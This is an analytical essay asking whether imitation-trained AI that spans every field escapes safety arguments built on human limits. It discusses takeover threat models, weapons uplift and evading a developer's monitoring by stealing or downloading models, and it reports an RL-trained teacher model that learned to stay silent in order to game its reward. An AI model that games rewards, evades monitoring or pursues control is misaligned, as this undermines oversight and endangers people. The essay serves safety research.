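In mathematics, the limit barely constrains anyone. The prime factors of a number follow from the number itself, yet nobody can find them when the number is large enough. The unit distance proof relied on results that were already in print, yet most experts expected the opposite answer. A model that could find everything in Cn(*K*) would be vastly superhuman, even though it would only be drawing out what people's knowledge already implied.

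Real text is also messier than *K*. Much of it is false, and fields contradict each other. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can't just combine all the statements it was trained on. It has to reject some of them, and choosing which ones takes judgement as well as deduction.

### New concepts from old data

Some ideas are neither deductions nor new observations. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, treats known cases as points in space and asks whether a mixture of them can reach a new point *x*:

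$$x=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If a weighted mixture of the known points can produce the new point without negative weights, the new point lies among them, and estimating its value is interpolation. If at least one weight has to be negative, the task is extrapolation. If no mixture works, the new point lies in a direction the data never varied in, and Ord calls the task hyperpolation.

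In the version with three hidden numbers, each question is a point whose coordinates are +1 or −1. A model trained on both experts can reach the new question by combining their questions with weights of 1, 1 and −1. This is extrapolation by Ord's definition, although Cunningham calls it interpolation. Neither expert can reach the new question by combining her own two questions, so she would have to move in a new direction. Breadth helps here by letting the model reach it with an ordinary calculation.

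Ord also shows that people can sometimes make the leap. Suppose scientists find that a curve has the equation

$$f(x)=\cos\sqrt{x^2+400}$$

The 400 in cos √(*x*² + 400) looks arbitrary. Replacing it with *y*² gives cos √(*x*² + *y*²), a circular ripple like one from a pebble dropped in a pond. The original curve is a slice through this ripple, 20 units from the centre. The full ripple is simpler than the slice, and though nobody could deduce it from the slice alone, someone might recognize it as the best explanation. Ord counts Mendelian inheritance and quantum mechanics among the scientific ideas that opened new directions.

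In 2024, Ord argued that models were poor at this, citing the fact that they had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. That evidence is now out of date, because models produced new mathematical results in 2026. His main claim may survive, because the unit distance proof applied existing concepts to a new problem and didn't need to invent a new concept. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction by ranking invention above interpolation and extrapolation.

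Astronomy offers a more direct test of whether a model that predicts the planets, as in the example of Tycho Brahe's records, would also find the laws behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them well, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then studied how it extrapolated from small amounts of information, to find out whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity:

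$$F=\frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted the forces the model predicted, they got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data, and tries to explain it. It compares the model's success to that of Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits without finding the force behind them.

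The training penalty is the same for any two methods that make the same predictions. A model that predicts Mars's motion correctly gets a low penalty, whether or not its method would also work for a falling apple. These results show that a model can predict extremely well without learning the concept a scientist would want. But the models were small and learned from simulated orbits instead of text, so the results don't show that a large language model would fail in the same way.

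A program that starts from different assumptions may still find a pattern that people miss. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical models beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few cues. He knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people for this reason.

### How long a chain of reasoning can get

Whether a real model could derive much of Cn(*K*) depends on its error rate. If each step independently has probability *p* of being right and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

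| Right on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Checking each step makes a long chain of reasoning much more likely to succeed. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, and a checker catches 99% of its mistakes and never rejects a correct step. If the model retries each step the checker rejects, its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 0.004% to about 90%. This is one reason long chains are more promising in mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check each step, than in history or medicine.

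If the model doesn't check its work, the real figures could be worse than the table suggests, because one mistake can cause others. Cunningham notes that a model trained to copy experts does worse the further it gets from situations experts are usually in. A model analysing a chess game might write that a player has captured the queen when nobody has. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has little to imitate after that, and it may continue as if the queen were gone. People make mistakes like this too, but they often look back at the board and correct them.

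Models can also fail to connect steps they know individually. Abreu and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues (2024) in which language models learned separate pieces of a route through a network but couldn't work out the full route from them.

Time is the other limit. With ten plausible ways to continue at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible chains of 20 steps, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. A model therefore needs a good sense of which steps are worth trying, which mathematicians and other specialists spend years acquiring.

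### What finished writing leaves out

Imitation may give a model a huge stock of human knowledge without the ability to learn that people used to build it. If Bob says something odd in a meeting, Alice may ask him what he means and change her mind only if his answer makes sense. A language model trained on the same remark just becomes more likely to produce it in a similar context. Models also seem to need far more examples than people do to pick up a pattern.

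This objection is reasonable, but people write down more of their methods than it allows for. Textbooks contain worked proofs, and scientists argue in print about why an experiment failed. The If Anyone Builds It page suggests that an AI could learn general patterns of thought from such examples and apply them faster and with fewer mistakes, or use a teacher's technique for something the teacher never tried. Still, published work omits most of the dead ends, so people's methods are harder to learn from text than their results.

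Programs that turn a photograph into a short video suggest how a model might learn to go beyond its input. As Ord explains, each training example pairs a still image with what happened next, so the program learns how to continue images in general. A language model might similarly learn something about discovery from what researchers in a field knew at one time and what they found out later. The scientific literature contains many such pairs, but it is unclear how well ordinary imitation training uses them.

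Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", which they don't define. It presumably means acquiring a skill that no demonstrator had and that isn't a combination of the demonstrators' skills. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can do this, since it learned Go entirely by playing against itself. But it relied on the result of each game to learn which moves had worked. Ord gives a similar account of how evolution produces new forms of life, in which random mutations supply the variety and the environment tests each result.

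Imitation training contains no such test. A trained imitator can still try out an idea, for example by writing and running a program, but the result won't carry over to its next conversation unless developers train the model on it.

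## Do arguments that imitators are safe survive this breadth?

Breadth undermines the claim that an imitator is safe because no person is capable enough to be a great danger. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that an imitator is safe because it would want what people want. Cohen and Hutter draw on both claims in their 2025 *AI Magazine* article.

Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans badly in both respects, and they expect an advanced imitator to imitate well. They conclude that anyone who predicts such a disaster has to defend every step of the scenario.

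### What nobody has ever done

A broad imitator already does things no person has done. Each of the ten specialists from earlier answers 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the others. Given one question from each field, a model that always answers as the right specialist gets all ten right about 35% of the time. Any one of the specialists would do so about once in 56,000 attempts. A judge could soon tell the model from a person, even though it answers every question just as people in that field do. So the fact that no person has done something doesn't show that a good imitator won't do it.

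Cohen and Hutter could reply that a perfect predictor of a single specialist would fail the ten questions just as she does. But this reply doesn't apply to a model that predicts text by many authors, or to one trained to write as a knowledgeable assistant.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Cohen and Hutter's paper on the EA Forum in 2024, raised a different objection. He argued that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. The chance that a person takes control is the chance that she tries, multiplied by the chance that she succeeds if she tries:

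$$P(\text{control}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

We can infer from history only that the share of people who would try, multiplied by their chance of success, is tiny. If that chance has always been close to zero, the share could be large or small.

Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper on the forum, replied that few people want that much power. He argued that someone who receives $10 million is more likely to invest it safely than to gamble it for $10 trillion, and he expects a good imitator to be similarly content. Barnett, who like Grilo had no data, answered that he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get and spend it.

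Barnett still agrees that imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubts that it will give AI systems "godlike powers". Breadth is a bigger problem for his reason than for Cohen and Hutter's second premise, because a model that knows every field may be able to do more than any person but wouldn't necessarily want everyone dead.

That premise has its own weakness, because some people do want humanity to die out, as Geoffrey Miller pointed out in the same discussion. If one demonstrator in 100,000 had that wish, a perfect imitator of all of them would imitate such a person in about ten of every million separate runs. Developers could lower the figure by choosing more carefully whom to imitate, but that would leave them less text to train on.

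### Could a planner hide inside an imitator?

Cohen and Hutter devote most of their paper to answering six arguments that an imitator might be far more dangerous than a person. Three of these, from David Krueger, Gwern and Yudkowsky, concern what a model could do with combined abilities.

Krueger argued that doing something in the best possible way is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore treat the people it observes as perfect planners, and then plan perfectly itself. For many goals, a perfect plan would begin with taking control of the world so that nothing could interfere. Cohen and Hutter answer that people obviously don't behave like this. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first take control of the world to make sure she gets it right. To keep the idea, a learner would have to treat people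 as planning perfectly in a few situations and like humans in the rest, which is a needlessly complicated explanation.

This argument is convincing against a perfect planner, but it doesn't rule out one that makes ordinary plans using every specialist's knowledge. If specialists write only about what they know, the training text contains few examples of a lawyer failing at chemistry. The text is then almost as consistent with a single author who is good at everything as it is with many specialists. Such a planner would be more capable than any person, though no more interested in conquering the world than people are.

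Gwern imagined a model that comes to believe it is writing the story of a superintelligent AI, and then acts the story out. Cohen and Hutter reply that the people who write such stories don't know how to take over the world, so the plans in their stories wouldn't work, even if the main character were connected to the internet.

Breadth weakens this rebuttal more than the other two, because the rebuttal depends entirely on what human authors can do. A broad model could write the hacking scene as a security engineer would and the laboratory scene as a biologist would, and few novelists could do both. The rebuttal still has some force, since a working plan needs more than accurate scenes. Its parts have to fit together, and it has to survive other people's attempts to stop it. No specialist has demonstrated how to do that on such a scale.

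Yudkowsky argued that a program able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan, and might discover that controlling people is the best way to reach its ends. Cohen and Hutter object that simulating people requires only human planning, which is fairly good but a little lazy. They also point out that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. If part of a model calculates which emails would get a factory to build some computers, the computers don't get built until something sends the emails. Breadth doesn't affect this second point, because a plan that draws on five fields also does nothing until something acts on it.

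### A theorem about unlikely events

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes a cautious imitator and proves that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge.

The imitator starts with a list of rules that the demonstrator might be following, and gives each rule a weight. As it watches the demonstrator, it raises the weight of rules that predict her actions well. Before each action, it considers the rules with the most weight and gives every possible action *a* the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

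$$\pi^{\text{im}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{top rules}} \pi(a \mid h)$$

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far. When the rules disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose one rule gives a 70% chance of sending a letter and a 30% chance of waiting, while another gives 50% to each. The imitator sends the letter 50% of the time, waits 30% of the time and asks for help the remaining 20%.

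Cohen and Hutter tried this in a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had more than half a million rules to consider. A typical run involved about 12,000 recommendations, and the imitator requested help with roughly 490 of them. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

As long as the demonstrator's true rule stays among the top ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than she does. Asking her for help can only add her own choices. If θ is the chance of asking, the total probability of an action therefore satisfies

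$$P^{\text{im}}(a \mid h) \le (1+\theta)\,P^{\text{dem}}(a \mid h)$$

Since θ is at most 1, the imitator can at most double the probability of any action, and an action the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero. Over *t* actions, the probability of an event can grow by a factor of at most 2<sup>*t*</sup>.

The theorem itself covers long sequences, in which the imitator asks for help less and less often. If an event has probability *p* under the demonstrator, its probability under the imitator is at most

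$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\ln\ln\!\left(1+\dfrac{(t^2 s/p)^{1/3}}{3}\right)\right)^{3}}, \qquad s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Here |*A*| is the number of possible actions, *w* is the true rule's starting weight, and α controls how many rules the imitator keeps in its top group. A smaller α means more rules and more questions. The bound doesn't cover cases where the true rule drops out of the top group, which happen with probability at most α/*w*.

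This bound approaches zero as *p* does, but far too slowly to be useful in practice. With two possible actions, 100 steps, a *w* of 0.1 and an α of 0.001, *p* has to be smaller than about 10<sup>−74,000</sup> before the bound falls below 100%. The doubling argument gives a much tighter bound here, although it still allows an increase by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The proof also needs several assumptions:

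- the demonstrator's true rule is on the imitator's list;
- the demonstrator stays available to answer questions;
- neither she nor the surroundings react differently depending on whether she or the imitator chose an action;
- the imitator's designers set α well below *w*.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the first is unrealistic in many settings. They also have no general advice on choosing α, because that requires estimating the weight of a rule that nobody knows.

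### Five steps in five fields

The demonstrator in the theorem doesn't have to be one person, because Cohen and Hutter's definition covers any rule for choosing actions, including one that involves chance. A single chemist fits the definition, as does a committee or an office that sends each job to whoever knows the subject. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics and gives "randomly sampled humans" as an example of whom to imitate.

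Suppose a project has five steps, each in a different field. A specialist has a 90% chance of succeeding at the step in her own field and a 10% chance at each of the others. The steps succeed or fail independently, and a single failure ends the project.

| Who chooses the actions | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One specialist throughout | 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000 |
| A specialist picked at random for each step | 0.12%, or about 1 in 840 |
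| A team that gives each step to the right specialist | 59% |
| A model that matches the right specialist at each step | 59% |

For a project with *n* steps, where *p* is the success rate inside a specialist's field and *q* the rate outside it, the model's advantage over one specialist is

$$\frac{p^n}{p\,q^{\,n-1}} = \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{n-1}$$

With these numbers it is 9<sup>4</sup>, or 6,561. Every step is ordinary work for somebody, so an inspector who checked the steps one by one would find nothing beyond human ability, even though no person working alone could complete the whole project.

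Suppose the demonstrator is one specialist and each step is a single action. By the doubling argument, the cautious imitator would finish the project at most 32 times as often as she does, or about once in 350 attempts, so it would be far less capable than the broad model.

If the demonstrator is instead the whole group, with each specialist acting only in her own field, it already has a 59% chance of finishing the project. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't help, because it only ensures that events unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Text from all over the internet is closer to this case.

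The example therefore invalidates any safety bound based on what one person can do, but not one based on what a pooled team can do. Cohen and Hutter's historical premise is closer to a bound on teams, which makes it stronger than it first appears. Emperors and dictators have had generals, engineers and tax collectors working for them, and none has gained control of all humanity. But a dictator's staff can refuse or change sides, and a single model has no such staff.

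The figure of 6,561 also overstates the team's advantage in many real situations. If a lone specialist can see that a step has failed and try again, she needs about 41 attempts on average to finish all five steps, while the team needs between five and six, so the advantage shrinks to a factor of about seven. She could also read a textbook or phone a colleague. The advantage is very large only when a mistake is final, for example because it uses up the only sample or alerts someone who can stop the project.

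A real model might also do worse than 59%, since Abreu and colleagues' model often failed to combine what different experts knew. If each of the four handovers between fields worked 80% of the time, the model would finish 24% of its attempts instead of 59%.

None of this shows that a model would aim to start a harmful project. Cohen and Hutter's case depends mainly on whether an imitator would develop aims that people don't have, and being good at five subjects doesn't give it such aims. An imitator that matched specialists in skill might also refuse whatever they would refuse.

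However, a specialist can refuse only what she recognizes as harmful. A chemist who gets a routine question about a by-product has no reason to object if she knows nothing about the other four steps of the plan. A model that imitates her will probably help too, but it may refuse if it is imitating someone who has read the whole plan.

### Why ordinary imitators lack the guarantee

Developers don't build language models that ask for help in the way the theorem requires. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody knows a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator, and that no leading model used this kind of training when they wrote the paper.

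An ideal version of an ordinary imitator averages the probabilities from all the rules it considers possible. Suppose it gives 1% of its weight to a rule under which the demonstrator would certainly drain a company's bank account, and the rest to rules under which she never would. It will drain the account 1% of the time, even if she never would. The cautious imitator uses the lowest probability instead, so it will never drain the account itself if it takes seriously at least one rule under which she wouldn't.

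Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where the imitator has too little evidence to rule out things that people wouldn't do. Breadth probably makes such situations more common. No one has specialist skill in five fields, so there is no record of how such a person behaves, and the model has to extrapolate from people who each had one of those skills.

Researchers found some evidence of the problem in Mixtral, a base model. They used reinforcement learning, which can strengthen rare behaviour, to train it as a teacher, and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited how far it could depart from the original model. Under the looser of two limits, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a steady reward.

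The stricter limit was roughly tight enough to block any behaviour that the original model showed less than once in 22,000 conversations. The teacher still became considerably more silent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, so they think the base model made such behaviour too likely, though this is a guess about the training text. Silence is also among the simplest behaviours, which their theory predicts are the hardest to rule out. A base model should be much less likely to produce by chance a working plan with steps in five fields.

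### Building the human limits in

Developers could also try to build a system that reasons like a person, instead of hoping that imitation produces one. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the London AI safety start-up Conjecture, aims for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". People would know in advance what such a system could and couldn't do, even without proof that its goals were good.

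According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", so matching human scores would not be enough. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) adds several design rules. Developers should assemble libraries of human-level parts for specific tasks, write the reasoning out in readable language and keep a person involved. They should not keep scaling models up without limit, release autonomous agents or swarms of them, rely on large models that nobody can interpret, or let training shape a system's whole behaviour from input to output.

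A language model that imitates every specialist breaks most of these rules, even if it never exceeds human level in any field. It is a single large network that people can't easily inspect, and training shapes everything it does. Conjecture's proposal therefore rejects the idea that imitating human behaviour is enough to make a system human-like.

The rules don't fully deal with breadth, though. Five parts that each match a specialist could finish the five-step project 59% of the time, so keeping each part at human level doesn't guarantee that the whole system stays there. Conjecture wants its systems to be general and useful, so they will have to combine parts from different fields. The main protection is then a person who reads the plan and can stop it. This is better than checking each part separately, but a reviewer who knows only one of the five fields can judge only one step well.

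The proposal is hard to assess because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, believing that other companies were racing to build powerful AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong said that *Cognitive Emulation* "sounds like a wish". Conjecture wanted systems to be as safe as humans, and for the same reasons, but another commenter objected that this requires knowing why humans are safe.

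Other readers questioned whether human ability is a fixed limit. People were bad at arithmetic until they invented a better way to write numbers, so a system that reasons like a person might also improve a great deal with better methods. Developers could also run many copies at high speed, which together might amount to a civilization smarter than ours. Conjecture's ban on swarms would prevent this only if everyone who gets hold of the system obeys it. Conjecture says that its approach, done well, would replace the risk of misaligned AI with the risk of people misusing it.

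## Is human-level skill in every field dangerous, and can it be limited?

Human-level skill in every field could be dangerous because some harmful projects need several kinds of expert, and a broad model could replace the ones a group lacks. Developers worry most about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model in June, describes making such weapons as work that takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails and has many bottlenecks. A biologist who tried would soon reach problems outside biology, and would need colleagues who were competent, though not necessarily brilliant, in fields she had never studied.

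Recruiting those colleagues is risky for the group because any of them may tell somebody. If the group has to approach four outsiders, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. Using a model in place of all four removes that risk. A company that runs the model on its own computers may still detect the group by watching for suspicious requests, but it can't monitor a copy that the group has downloaded.

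### How developers judge the danger

Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI was concerned about "novice uplift", meaning help that lets people with little scientific knowledge make dangerous weapons. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said AI was not yet creating completely unknown biological threats.

Anthropic draws a similar line with two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known types of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

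Neither threshold quite fits a model that is only human-level in every field. CB-2 requires exceptional depth, while CB-1 is about people with little relevant training. A biologist with a PhD who needs a competent engineer falls between the two. Anthropic's guide for its expert assessors covers her case better. They rate a model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. A score of 2 includes filling gaps in neighbouring fields, and a 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A model that matched a specialist in every field but never did better would presumably score 3.

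In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are compatible, because a model can improve an expert team's chances without replacing the best specialist in the world.

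Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced approaches that the assessors considered new. When it did go beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. Several assessors said that few people could provide, on demand, the help it gave in putting together a whole design from published knowledge.

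This is roughly what one would expect from a broad imitator, although Mythos 5 had mixed training. The model's weakness at inventing things is a good reason to place it below CB-2, but it offers little protection against a project that only needs known methods from several fields. The model's poor judgement probably offers more protection. It sometimes carried out plans with flaws it had already detected, and it missed how errors add up over many steps.

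Anthropic's strongest evidence that breadth can replace a specialist comes from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each team spent 16 hours planning how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

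Anthropic says this suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams is a small sample. If all six were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The specialists still noticed things the model missed, such as a conflict between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2. That judgement rests partly on the opinions of very few people, who didn't always agree. Two of the chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1 rated it as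 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a similar gap between applying existing knowledge and predicting what people don't know. In one test, scientists wrote up procedures from their own laboratories, introduced a mistake into each and described what went wrong. Astra identified the problem in 48% of cases, above OpenAI's threshold of 36%, which was the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. The test targets hands-on knowledge that isn't online, so models seem to have picked up at least some tacit skill from text.

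Astra did worse at predicting laboratory measurements, and it fell below OpenAI's threshold on all four current tests of this kind. On one, its predictions explained about 40% of the variation in how well altered versions of a human protein worked, short of the 60% threshold. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, having set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Still, the weakness makes sense, because the result of a new measurement may not follow from anything already published.

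### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

Good advice is useful only if people can act on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with little or no experience do laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 participants worked alone on tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous questions.

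Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also reached more of the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

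The trial is stronger evidence against a very large benefit for these novices than against a moderate one. Its planners expected 19% of people without models and 40% of those with them to finish. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

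Experts may benefit more from a model's help because they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues make this point, but their trial included no experts, so they couldn't measure the difference. The chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic did report that the more expertise they had, the more they got out of it.

The trial provides even less evidence about breadth. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate tasks within one field. Nobody had to solve the problems outside biology that make a real project need several experts, so a model had little chance to replace missing colleagues. The models are also old now, since most dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 arrived partway through the study. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, which seems right given how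 much better later models do on laboratory questions.

### Leaving a field out of the training text

Anthropic limits dangerous knowledge mainly by controlling who can use it. Claude Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but classifiers detect questions about subjects such as biology and, in Anthropic's apps, pass them to an older model. A biologist with a harmless question may therefore get a worse answer unless the company grants her access. The knowledge remains in the model, and Anthropic admits that a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of reaching it, for example by stealing the model.

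A developer could instead remove the subject from the training text, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with weapons-relevant biology in *Deep Ignorance*. A simple program searched every document for a list of technical terms and kept the 92% or so that contained few or none of them. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored almost half of them, which it classified as harmless.

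The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When they scored possible answers separately instead of showing the model a list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. Further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject did not fully restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training.

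However, the filtered models could generally still answer questions about the missing material if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, prevented this, but it failed when the researchers also retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such a passage could often read it without the model's help, though this is less reassuring if the person doesn't understand the field.

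Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried a more precise method. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, while its scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an ordinary model with about 1/30 of the computing power.

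Filtering became more effective as the models grew. But the largest of them was still tiny compared with leading chatbots, and bigger models may learn more from the material that filters miss. GPT-2, for example, was trained on English web pages but learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

Losing medical knowledge would also make a general assistant much less useful, since many people ask about their health. Removing a narrower subject would take away less, but its useful and dangerous parts may be hard to separate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could recover some of the value by keeping the removed material in a separate database that its model can consult only for trusted users.

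A model might also work out the missing knowledge from what remains. If *K* is everything in the original text and *R* is what the filter removes, reasoning can't recover a conclusion *c* only if

$$c \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K \setminus R)$$

In Cunningham's example of three hidden numbers, deleting every mention of the answer 2 would not hide it, because the other three answers imply it. Deleting one of those three would work. A filter should therefore be most reliable for measurements that nothing else implies, and least reliable for conclusions that follow from ordinary textbooks. Current models have difficulty combining scattered facts, which gives some protection, but it would be unwise to rely on this as models improve.

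A filter can obstruct a project that needs several fields by removing just one of them. If the broad model in the five-step project lost its special skill in one field, its chance of finishing would fall from 59% to about 7%. But a group could restore the chance to 59% by recruiting a human expert in that field. Filtering one field therefore forces the group to find one colleague, which is much easier than finding four.

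Developers may already be holding some skills back. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and placed it below CB-2. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz says the model is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats partly because the company avoided relevant training. This is a commentator's interpretation. Avoiding extra training in a subject is also a much milder step than deleting the subject from the original training text.

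### Separate specialist models

A developer could also build separate models for fields such as law and chemistry, and give each customer only the ones they need. Luo and colleagues' small neuroscience model shows that a specialist model can be good at its subject without learning much else. A thief who stole one model would get expertise in only one field, and the developer could guard its virology model far more closely than its tax model.

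The boundaries between fields would be hard to draw. A chemistry model has to learn to read and reason from a lot of general text, which contains bits of every other field. Developers could instead train one large network but confine each subject to its own part, which they could remove later. Rathi and Radford mention one such method, gradient routing. In principle it tolerates some mislabelled text, because the network learns where related material belongs.

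Separate models for each field would lose the main benefit of breadth. Suggesting fish oil for the cold fingers of Raynaud's syndrome requires knowledge of both medicine and nutrition, so a model limited to either field couldn't do it.

Specialist models would be much less of an obstacle to someone who already had a plan, because she could carry each answer from one model to the next. A group with access to all the models would have a pooled team again, and perhaps no single model would receive enough of the plan to trigger a refusal. Specialist models therefore limit breadth only if someone also controls who can use which combination, and customers can get around that control by sharing accounts.

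### Imitating one named person

The narrowest option is to imitate one person. A perfect imitation of a particular lawyer would have no more breadth than she does, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem would be more useful if she were the only demonstrator.

One person doesn't write nearly enough text to train such a model from scratch. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for 40 years would produce about 15 million words, less than half the amount of Catalan in GPT-3's training data. Adding everything she had read would help, but two hours of reading a day for those 40 years comes to fewer than half a billion words, roughly 0.2% of what Talkie's developers used.

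Developers would therefore have to start with a broad model and train it further to imitate the lawyer. The result might answer like her while still containing the chemist's knowledge. Rathi and Radford argue that removing an ability from a base model is extremely hard. O'Brien and colleagues took models whose dangerous knowledge had been suppressed after training, and trained them a little more on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to that knowledge. The suppression quickly stopped working. Models that had never learned the dangerous subject still lacked knowledge of it. Someone who obtained a copy of the model trained to imitate the lawyer might recover the chemist's knowledge just as easily.

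A model that perfectly imitated one competent lawyer would be much less useful than one that imitated every specialist, because it couldn't help with anything outside law. It would still be easy to copy, so a thousand clients could consult it at once. But it might not stay ignorant of other fields. If the real lawyer had a chemistry problem that mattered to her, she would open a textbook or phone a chemist. A faithful imitator with internet access would do the same, and it could get through the textbook in minutes.
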